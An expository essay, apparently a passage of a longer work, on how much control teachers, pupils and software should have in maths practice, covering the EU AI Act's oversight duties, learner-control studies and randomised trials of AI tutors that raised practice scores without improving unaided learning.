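| What the person must be able to do | What this could mean for a teacher |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it | She knows that it judges pupils only by their answers, and she can see what it has set |
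| Remain aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much | Her training covers this, with examples of wrong choices |
| Interpret its output correctly | She knows that a grey bar means too little data, not a lack of progress |
| Ignore, override or reverse its output | She can replace a problem or change a pupil's estimated level |
| Interrupt the system | She can switch off automatic selection |

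Schools have duties as well. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them in it. A school that bought a well-designed system but gave its teachers no time to learn it could fail to meet these duties.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were not ready.

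Article 14 requires oversight that suits the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. It doesn't prescribe a level of automation or require a person to approve every decision. At level 5 of the 1978 scale, a teacher can reject a problem before it goes out. Level 7 could also be enough for a choice as minor as the next fractions problem, if she can replace the problem afterwards and switch the software off. Level 7 would be much harder to defend for deciding which school a child may attend, because a child who has lost a place may not get it back.

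Levels 9 and 10 are hard to reconcile with the Act, since a teacher can't properly monitor software that decides what to tell her. On Molenaar's scale, the teacher monitors the software at levels 1 to 3, but usually nobody does at level 4. A school that used level 4 software for a high-risk purpose would have to assign someone to monitor it.

A higher level of automation may look less safe but allow better oversight. A teacher at level 5 who had to approve every problem for a whole class would soon be clicking without reading. At level 7, she could spend ten minutes on the answers of five pupils the software had flagged, and would have a better chance of noticing that it had misjudged one of them.

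## How much control should students have over their practice?

A teacher who has no time to check every problem the software picks could let her pupils choose some of them. Each pupil has only his own work to think about, and he knows things the software has no record of, such as whether he guessed the last answer. But he may choose whatever is easy, or know too little about a topic, such as fractions, to tell what he needs to practise next.

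His control may also vary from one decision to another. Vincoli, Scholz and Nagashima (2026), in *I Think I Would Rather Decide What to Do*, give examples for each of the four areas of control, which might look like this in a fractions lesson:

| Decision | If the pupil has control | If the software has control |
|---|---|---|
| Content | He repeats problems he has practised before | It assigns a harder problem, based on its estimate of what he knows |
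| Help and feedback | He asks for a hint when he wants one | It gives a hint after several wrong answers |
| Data | He keeps his results from his teacher | It sends them to her without telling him |
| Working with others | He picks a partner | It pairs pupils according to their results |

Choosing content involves several smaller decisions, such as the topic, the difficulty, whether the problem is about pizzas or ropes, and when to stop. Researchers call it learner control when students make these decisions and program control when the software does. The older research was mainly about content and pace.

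### An average near zero

*Updated Meta-Analysis of Learner Control Within Educational Technology* (Karich, Burns and Maki, 2014) combined 18 studies from 1996 to 2012. On average, learner control improved results by 0.05 standard deviations, which would move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The effect was not statistically significant, and in maths it was −0.03.

Earlier summaries had found much the same. *A Meta-Analysis of Learner Control In Computer-Based Learning Environments*, which covers studies from the Apple II era, found that more learner control lowered achievement by a negligible 0.04 standard deviations. Karich and colleagues had thought that better technology might change this result, but it didn't. Kurtz (2014) reports in *Review Casts Doubt on Importance of Learner Control in Computerized Instruction* that they concluded learner control was probably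 not why educational technology helps students.

The average covers very different programs, however. A German review for teachers, Clearinghouse Unterricht's *Ist Lernsoftware wirklich effektiver, wenn SchülerInnen den Lernprozess selbst in die Hand* (2017), explains that a program counted as learner-controlled if students controlled at least one feature, such as the pace or the order of exercises. A program that only let students set the pace therefore counted the same as one that let them choose everything. The effect was much larger in social studies and history, at 0.42, but that figure comes from only two studies.

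The average effect can also be near zero because choosing helps some students and harms others. Clearinghouse Unterricht describes an experiment by Kopcha and Sullivan that suggests such a split. Pupils in the fifth and sixth grades practised adding and subtracting whole numbers, and one version of the program let them skip examples and exercises. Pupils who already knew more were better at judging which version would suit them. Those who knew less learned most when they couldn't skip anything.

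This is a reason to give control first to pupils who already know the topic fairly well. For them, the meta-analysis is not a strong argument against choice, since choice seems to do little harm on average. But a teacher who gives a whole class the same freedom may harm the pupils who are furthest behind.

### A choice of three

In a safer arrangement, the software narrows the options and the student makes the final choice. In *Selecting Learning Tasks*, Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer (2008) tested this with 55 Dutch vocational students who were learning how diet and exercise affect body weight. Some students got one task at a time, while others chose from three. Choosing from three corresponds to level 3 of the 2000 list, except that the student chooses instead of the teacher.

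The experiment also varied whether the tasks suited the student. For some students, the software adapted the difficulty and the amount of help to how well they were doing and how much effort the tasks took. Each of the other students got the tasks that the software had selected for a different student in one of the adaptive groups.

Adapting the tasks improved students' scores on a test a week later. Students with adapted tasks averaged 13.6 points out of 17 and the others 12.0, after adjusting for the first group's extra practice time. Having a choice made no significant difference to the scores. Students who had a choice reported putting more effort into learning, but they didn't find the work more interesting.

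The choice was small because the three tasks were equally difficult, came with the same amount of help, and differed only in details such as the age and habits of the person in the problem. Similarly, a pupil might choose between problems about pizzas and problems about ropes but add the same fractions either way. He can't choose badly, but he also can't do much to match the practice to his needs.

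The same researchers then tested whether such a choice works better when the options are more varied. In *Combining shared control with variability over surface features* (Corbalan, Kester and Van Merriënboer, 2009), 94 vocational students each did 12 tasks on heredity. For some, each new task was about a different kind of living thing and a different trait, such as the colour of a person's hair after the length of a guinea pig's fur. Others stayed with one kind of living thing and one trait throughout. A week later, 86 of them took a test with 12 new problems. The average scores come from *Shared Control and Task Variability*, the chapter on this experiment in Corbalan's dissertation:

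| | Software picked the task | Student picked from three |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks similar to the last one | 6.43 | 5.26 |
| Tasks different from the last one | 5.70 | 7.04 |

Choice made almost no difference overall, with averages of about 6.1 with or without it. But students who chose their tasks did significantly better when the options were varied than when they were similar. Corbalan and colleagues suggest that picking from three nearly identical tasks feels pointless and may frustrate people, though they didn't measure how much control the students felt they had. Students who chose from varied tasks did not do significantly better than either group without a choice, so the experiment is stronger evidence against offering a choice of similar tasks than for offering a choice of varied ones.

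Another experiment in the dissertation compared two kinds of choice. Students who could choose tasks by visible details, such as the plant or animal involved, picked a varied set and later needed less effort on the test. Students who could choose which steps of the solution to complete got no such benefit. Beginners often don't notice the differences that matter for solving a problem. A pupil can easily see that a problem is about pizzas but may not see that 1/2 + 1/4 requires rewriting only one fraction, while 1/2 + 1/3 requires rewriting both.

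### Handing control back

Besides test scores, another reason to let pupils choose is that it gives them practice at self-regulated learning, in which learners set their own goals, monitor their progress and adjust how they study. Software that picks every problem does much of this for them. The pupils who most need the software to choose may therefore also most need to learn to choose for themselves.

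Molenaar proposes hybrid human-AI regulation, in which the software makes most of the decisions at first and hands them to pupils as their skills grow. The table shows the plan's four degrees. It is based on the version in Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *FLoRA*, with added examples from a fractions lesson.

| Degree | Who monitors | Who decides what to change | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation | The software, and the pupil knows that it does | The software, which may change a great deal | It notices that he is stuck and takes him back to an earlier topic |
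| Co-regulation | The software, in a way the pupil can follow | The software, in small steps | It picks each problem and shows him a graph of his progress |
| Shared regulation | The software, in a way the pupil can follow | The pupil, with suggestions from the software | It suggests harder problems, and he decides whether to switch |
| Self-regulation | The pupil | The pupil | He notices that he keeps forgetting common denominators and chooses problems to practise them |

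Most scales of automation, including Molenaar's own six levels for classrooms, give the machine more control at each higher level. In hybrid regulation, however, pupils are supposed to end up with less automation than they started with, much as a driving instructor with a second set of pedals brakes less often as the learner improves.

Li and colleagues confusingly call AI regulation the "final goal". They appear to mean a system that adjusts its own support as each learner progresses, which is separate from who picks the problems. *Hybrid Human-AI Regulation*, on the European Union's research site CORDIS, describes Molenaar's project as transferring decisions from the technology to the learner.

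Somebody has to decide when a pupil is ready for the next degree. The project plans an algorithm to help select the best degree for each learner. If the algorithm changed the degree by itself, this would be adaptive automation, except that it would respond to the pupil's skill instead of his workload. The pupil would then control his practice only when the software rated him ready, and a wrong rating could keep him waiting for months. If he could ask for more control, he would get some practice at judging his own readiness.

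Like other scales, the four degrees leave out some useful arrangements. A pupil might monitor his own understanding but leave the decision to the software, for example by pressing a button to report that he had guessed. In the table, whenever the software decides, it also does the monitoring.

### Better practice, uncertain learning

Radboud University's *Hybrid Human-AI Regulation* describes a project for pupils aged 10 to 14. The project adds an app to the Dutch program Gynzy. CORDIS reports on the work up to 31 July 2025. Pupils in the co-regulation degree, who could see their progress and how the software selected problems, did more problems and got more of them right. The effects on their learning were "not yet conclusive".

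Better practice should lead to more learning, but a pupil who does forty problems instead of thirty may only be repeating what he could already do. The researchers also want to know whether pupils become better at regulating themselves, which requires following them for longer.

By July 2025 the project had developed only the two middle degrees. It was still preparing AI regulation for pupils who struggle despite adaptive software, and had not yet designed self-regulation, so it could not yet test the central idea that pupils who move through the degrees end up needing the software less.

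### Easy, medium or hard

*Exploring shared control in upper primary school learners* (Kooi, Knoop-van Campen and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of shared regulation. For a week, fifth-graders at four Dutch schools practised calculating volumes with Gynzy. On a second tablet, pupils each set a goal, followed their progress and chose between easy, medium and hard problems. Gynzy then picked problems they had about an 85%, 75% or 65% chance of getting right. In a set of twelve, that meant about two, three or four wrong answers on average.

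These settings are relative to the pupil's ability. In the simple Elo formula, a pupil with an ability of 0.2 who chose "hard" would get a problem with a difficulty of about −0.4. A stronger pupil with an ability of 2 who chose "easy" would get a harder problem, with a difficulty of about 0.3. The pupil chooses how much of a challenge he wants, and the software selects a problem to match.

Kooi and colleagues found four patterns among the 98 pupils they analysed:

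| Pattern | Pupils | Typical number of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Left the difficulty alone | 17 | None |
| Switched mostly to hard | 13 | Fewer than two |
| Switched mostly to easy | 30 | Almost three |
| Switched among all three | 38 | Four or five |

The pupils who preferred easy problems were weaker at maths, on average, than those who preferred hard ones or switched often, so their choice may have been sensible rather than lazy. But they got fewer problems right than the software predicted for the difficulty they had chosen. They may have made less effort because they expected the work to be easy, or they may have lacked an earlier skill, such as multiplication, that even the easiest problems on volume required. Pupils without that skill would have needed to practise a different topic, which the app didn't offer.

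It is also hard to tell why 17 pupils never changed the difficulty. Some may have checked their progress and decided that medium was right, which is a form of self-regulation. Others may have been too busy with the maths to think about the setting. The record would be the same in either case. Similarly, the pupils who switched often may have been adjusting the difficulty carefully or just trying the buttons.

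Pupils in all four groups did better on a test at the end of the week than at the start, and the groups' gains did not differ significantly. But the study does not show whether choice contributed to this improvement, because every pupil had a choice. Similar pupils without one might have gained as much, or more, from the same 20 minutes of teaching in each lesson, practice with immediate feedback, goals and graphs of their progress.

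The 17 pupils who never changed the difficulty setting can't serve as the missing comparison group. They had the same buttons, goals and graphs as everyone else, and the researchers hadn't assigned them to leave the setting alone, so whatever led them to leave it alone could explain any difference between them and the others. With only 13 to 38 pupils in each group, the study could also have missed a real difference in gains.

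A stronger test would assign pupils at random to three groups. In the first, the software would always aim for a 75% chance of success. In the second, pupils would choose the difficulty. Each pupil in the third would get the settings that a partner in the second had chosen, much as some of Corbalan's students got tasks meant for somebody else. If the pupils who chose learned more than their partners, it would be because they had made the choice themselves or because it suited them, not simply because they had practised at those settings.

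Earlier studies of difficulty had conflicting results. According to Kooi and colleagues, Papoušek and Pelánek found that secondary school students who chose harder geography questions learned faster without losing motivation. Jansen and others studied maths software that set the difficulty itself, and found that pupils given easier problems completed more of them and learned more. The right difficulty may depend on the subject and the pupil, which is a reason to let someone adjust it, but that person need not be the pupil.

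The Dutch study also shows that a pupil can have a control that hardly affects his work. On a third topic, Gynzy's problems varied so little in difficulty that choosing "easy" might not produce easier ones, and the researchers excluded the topic from their results.

### What pupils want to decide

Vincoli and colleagues interviewed 16 German secondary school students, aged 12 to 18, and showed them eight picture stories about AI in the classroom. Each of the four kinds of decision had two stories, one in which the student had full control and one in which the AI did. Each story had a good and a bad ending. In one story, a student chooses easy homework, and the teacher then sets a test either on what he practised or on something else.

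The students felt most strongly about their data. One called it "what I am", and others said that constant monitoring would make them anxious about mistakes or about seeing their teacher the next day. They were more willing to give up control over content. They expected many students to pick easy work to save time, and generally preferred to let a teacher or an AI system choose. Some worried, though, that giving people different tasks would be unfair.

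Students were more divided about help. One liked the idea of an AI tutor for everybody because a teacher can't see every problem, while another thought only a person could see whether an explanation had worked. For group work, students appreciated help with organisation but doubted that AI could understand how classmates get along. They wanted teachers to have the final say.

Two of these preferences conflict, because software can't choose suitable problems without recording a pupil's answers. A pupil who wants it to choose therefore has to share some data, though he might still control who else sees it. A program could use his answers to pick the next problem without showing his teacher every mistake, but then she might not notice when he needed help. Some of the students wanted to share their results with teachers for that reason.

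Sixteen volunteers in one country can show a range of opinions but not how common each one is. The researchers recruited them through a school or personal contacts, and four of the students didn't name any AI tool they had used. The students were also reacting to stories, and someone who is happy for an imaginary AI to choose his homework might feel differently after a month of it. Even a lasting preference wouldn't show which arrangement would teach him more. The stories gave all the control to one side, so the students didn't react to an arrangement like the Dutch one, in which a pupil picks the difficulty and the software finds the problem.

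## What do students lose when software does the work for them?

When Dutch pupils chose between easy, medium and hard problems, they still had to calculate every volume themselves. A chatbot can do the calculations too. If a pupil types in 1/2 + 1/3, it returns 5/6 with the working.

In a power plant or a car, this kind of help is the reason for automating, because people want electricity or a safe journey, and the practice that operators and drivers get is a by-product. The pupil's teacher, however, already knows that the answer is 5/6 and sets the problem only so that the pupil will be better at adding fractions afterwards. Automating the pupil's work can therefore do harm even if the chatbot solves every problem correctly, because the pupil could be left unable to add fractions. A pilot's fading skills would matter much less if the autopilot were perfect.

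### Teaching, planning and the exercise itself

Software can take over three kinds of work in a lesson, and each leaves the pupil with something different to do:

| Work | What the software does | What is left for the pupil |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's decisions | Picks the next problem | Adding the fractions and judging whether he understands |
| The pupil's planning and monitoring | Tells him what he keeps getting wrong and when he has practised enough | Adding the fractions |
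| The exercise | Adds the fractions | Copying the answer |

Pupils lose the work through which they learn when software solves problems for them, but not when it only picks the problems, which is a teaching task. Planning and monitoring their own study are intermediate cases. Pupils can learn fractions without doing much of either, but schools want them to manage their own studying eventually, so Molenaar proposes handing these decisions over to them gradually.

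Molenaar's six levels mainly rank how much control the software has over the teacher's decisions, so they can be a poor guide to how much of an exercise the pupil does himself.

Which part of a task is the exercise depends on the aim of the lesson. Finding a common denominator is the exercise for a pupil learning to add fractions. For an older pupil learning to solve equations that happen to contain fractions, it may be a chore, and a calculator that does it could leave him more time to think about the equation.

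### Two AI tutors in a Turkish high school

In autumn 2023, nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey took part in a randomised trial of AI help with maths exercises. The trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), compared two tutors based on OpenAI's GPT-4 with ordinary practice.

Each class had four 90-minute sessions. In each one, the teacher reviewed a topic the class had already covered, the students practised, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems. The practice and the exam both counted towards students' grades, so they had a reason to get the practice problems right as well as to learn from them.

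The researchers varied only what students could use during practice. The control group used their textbook and notes. Other classes also had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had extra instructions meant to protect learning. The table shows the control group's average scores. The figures for the other two groups are those averages plus the estimated effect of the AI.

| Help during practice | Practice score | Exam score, without AI |
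|---|---|---|
| Textbook and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The size of the exam loss is uncertain (95% interval about 3% to 30%).

The working paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the instructions for both tutors. GPT Tutor was instructed never to give the full solution. It had to ask what the student had done so far and where they were stuck, then give as little information as possible, and at most the next step. It could confirm a correct answer. Unlike GPT Base, it also had the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes.

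These safeguards removed nearly all the harm. The estimated loss on the exam was 0.4 percentage points, with an interval from about 3 points worse to 2 points better. But students who had more than doubled their practice scores learned no more than those with a textbook. The trial also can't show which safeguard mattered, because GPT Tutor both withheld answers and gave more accurate help.

When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answers to the practice problems, it was right only 51% of the time, so its explanations may have misled students. To check this, they looked at the practice problems on which it most often reasoned wrongly. Students with GPT Base got lower marks on those problems. If they had absorbed the faulty reasoning, they should also have done worse on the matching exam problems, but they did not clearly do so. The estimated effect of arithmetic errors was larger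 but also uncertain. The most common message to GPT Base was "What is the answer?", which also suggests that students were copying.

### An assistant with the right answers

Experiments in which the AI already had the correct solutions are a cleaner test of whether help does harm even when it contains no mistakes. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, asked American adults to solve fractions problems, starting with ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some could ask an assistant based on GPT-5 that appeared beside the problems. After about ten minutes the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. They could skip any problem without penalty.

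| Experiment | Practice | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | With AI | 57% | 20% |
| First | Without AI | 73% | 11% |
| Second | With AI | 71% | 10% |
| Second | Without AI | 77% | 7% |

The first experiment probably exaggerated the effect. The researchers left out people who had solved fewer than three of the twelve practice problems, but somebody who couldn't add fractions could pass that test by copying from the AI. This excluded 25% of the people without AI and only 3% of those with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. The second experiment tested everybody before the AI appeared, and the gap between the groups shrank from 16 percentage points to 6. That gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in skipping was not, so the evidence that people gave up more easily is weaker than the evidence that they did worse.

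In the second experiment, 61% of those with AI said they had used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, almost the same share as the group without AI. The people who wanted answers may simply have been less willing to make an effort, though they had done about as well as the others on the first test.

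These participants were adults whose pay didn't depend on their answers. Most had presumably learned fractions years before, and ten minutes with an assistant is very unlikely to have erased that knowledge. They may have done worse alone because they hadn't warmed up, or because they had got used to quick answers and resented having to work again. The experiments show that accurate help can make people do worse alone soon afterwards, but they don't measure how much less a pupil would learn over a term.

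A more capable model might not solve the problem, since it also gives students better answers to copy. The meta-analysis *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education* found no significant difference in effect between versions of ChatGPT, although it compared only older ones.

### Is it laziness?

Students who let software do an exercise may also stop planning and checking their work. This is called "metacognitive laziness", a term from a laboratory experiment in which 117 university students worked on an essay. One group could use ChatGPT, another could chat with a human expert, a third had tools that analysed their writing, and a fourth had no extra help.

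The ChatGPT group improved their essays the most, but the groups did not differ significantly in how much they learned about the topic or how well they could apply it elsewhere. They did differ in how often, and in what order, they planned, read and checked their work.

The name implies more than these results show. "Laziness" suggests that students could have made the effort but didn't care to, yet the groups were equally motivated afterwards. A student who asks ChatGPT to check an essay may also be spending the effort on something else. The experiment found better essays without a matching gain in knowledge, but it found no loss of knowledge. With about thirty people per group, it could have missed a moderate difference in either direction.

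The Turkish trial offers more direct evidence that students can misjudge what they have learned. Students with GPT Base did worse on the exam but did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better when they hadn't. A pupil who gets a page of answers right with help has little sign that he couldn't have done it alone.

### Exams with AI and exams without it

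Better work is easy to mistake for learning. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) criticises a meta-analysis of 69 studies for making this mistake. The meta-analysis was meant to measure the effect of ChatGPT and similar tools on learning, but it reported an improvement of about 0.7 standard deviations in academic performance. A student who crams the night before a test may perform well but remember little afterwards.

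*A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) treats productivity and learning separately for programming courses. It combines 11 results from ten studies in which some students learned with AI and others without.

| Final exam | Average effect of having had AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI allowed for the students who had learned with it | +0.76 standard deviations | 0.24 to 1.28 |
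| No AI allowed | −0.06 standard deviations | −0.36 to 0.24 |

The overall average of +0.14 combines exams taken with AI and exams taken without it, so it doesn't describe either kind. When students could use AI in the exam, the result measures how well student and software perform together, which matters to an employer but is weak evidence of what the student could do alone. Only four of the ten studies were experiments, and the interval for exams without AI is wide enough to include a modest benefit or a modest loss.

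The same split appeared in a university course on mathematical proofs. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports that 75 students, chosen at random, got access to an AI support system earlier than 78 others. The 75 handed in better homework while only they had access. On the next exam, which everyone took without AI, they averaged 70.0 and the others 71.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

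### When students learned more

AI help sometimes leaves students better able to work on their own. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of the evidence, warns that general-purpose chatbots without safeguards can let students skip the struggle through which they acquire skills. But an experiment with this kind of chatbot found that students learned more with it.

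Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar subject, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. About half could use any AI they liked. All the students then took a test without AI, and nearly all came back a week later for another test and essay, again without AI.

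| Assessment without AI | Average without earlier AI access | Gain from earlier AI access |
|---|---|---|
| Test on the same day | 56.3% correct | 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) |
| Test a week later | 50.0% correct | 3.9 percentage points (0.21 standard deviations) |
| Essay a week later | Not a percentage | 0.24 standard deviations |

Neither gain after a week was statistically significant, though both came fairly close. The first-day gain may be overstated, because students who had been allowed AI were also more likely to break the test's rules. Excluding those who admitted doing so reduces the gain to 0.15 standard deviations. Nobody broke the rules a week later.

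The students most often used AI to explain concepts. They also spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes argue that students who have AI write their essays miss what they would have learned by writing and have less reason to read carefully, since understanding the subject no longer improves the essays they hand in.

Their data fit this account but don't prove it. Students who had AI do the writing handed in essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the group without AI. A week later, their unaided essays were slightly worse than that group's. But these students made up only 9% of AI users, probably six or seven people, and had chosen to work this way. Students who used AI only to help them work kept most of their advantage on the tests.

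Experiments that steer students towards one way of using AI provide better evidence, because they don't leave the choice to the students. Contractor and Reyes found six of these, including the Turkish trial, in which everybody with AI had the same underlying tool. In four of the six, students did better on later tests, by 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations, when a prompt, a set procedure or a note-taking task kept them working. In the other two, students learned no more from a tutor with built-in support than from ordinary ChatGPT, and students given written advice pasted questions less often but didn't score higher on exams.

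They also combined 14 other studies of how AI affects learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 58th percentile. This doesn't contradict the result for programming exams without AI, since the intervals overlap. Many of the AI systems in this research are also specially designed tutors, which may teach better than an ordinary chatbot.

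*On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) describes a trial by Kestin and colleagues in which physics undergraduates learned more from a carefully designed AI tutor than from classes where they worked actively on problems. The trial measured learning only immediately afterwards. *StudentBench* (2026) compared AI tutors with human ones for the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, and found equivalent gains. Both kinds of tutor could see a student's mistakes on a first test but not the questions on the second. The researchers excluded sessions in which students made little effort or kept switching to other browser tabs, so the result applies to students who were trying to learn. LearnLM, with a human tutor checking its messages, also did at least as well as human tutors alone.

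Time may explain some of the disagreement. Contractor and Reyes gave everybody the same 35 minutes, and most students used all of it. At home, a pupil who finishes his homework in five minutes can stop. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the AI users who finished their homework fastest accounted for most of the loss in exam scores. AI users who took as long as students without AI scored as well as they did. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which analyses millions of answers on a commercial maths platform, also concludes that students have spent less time on problems and learned less from them since ChatGPT appeared. It compares problems that are easy to hand to a chatbot with ones that are hard to, and supervised work with unsupervised work. Its conclusion is less certain than a randomised trial's would be, but it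 covers nearly three years of ordinary studying.

### Compared with being out of the loop

A student who copies answers and an operator who only watches a machine both make fewer choices, and both may do badly when they have to work alone. A pupil who reads a finished solution, for example, doesn't have to consider which denominator to use. Bastani and colleagues also make this comparison, citing FAA advice that pilots should limit their use of autopilot to keep up their skills.

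But an operator who takes over usually lacks information about what the system is doing, which a good display or a few minutes' briefing can provide. A pupil in an exam already has the whole problem in front of him, and more information won't help if he has never learned to find a common denominator.

The operator's loss also does little damage until the machine fails, which may never happen, while the pupil's loss can harm him without any failure. He will have to take the exam without the software, and even if he always has a chatbot otherwise, he needs some grasp of fractions to notice when its answer makes no sense or to follow next year's algebra.

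Bainbridge worried that experts' skills would fade and that their successors would never acquire them. Pupils resemble the successors. According to Contractor and Reyes, a three-month experiment by Autor and colleagues found a similar difference among patent lawyers. Using an AI drafting assistant improved senior lawyers' later work without it, but not junior lawyers'. The seniors may have known enough to learn from correcting the drafts.

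A junior lawyer's draft is useful to a client even if the lawyer learns nothing from writing it, so a law firm faces a trade-off between output and learning. A plant's owner can likewise accept some loss of skill in return for years of better output. The students in the Turkish trial had much less to gain, because the only purpose of their practice answers was to help them learn.
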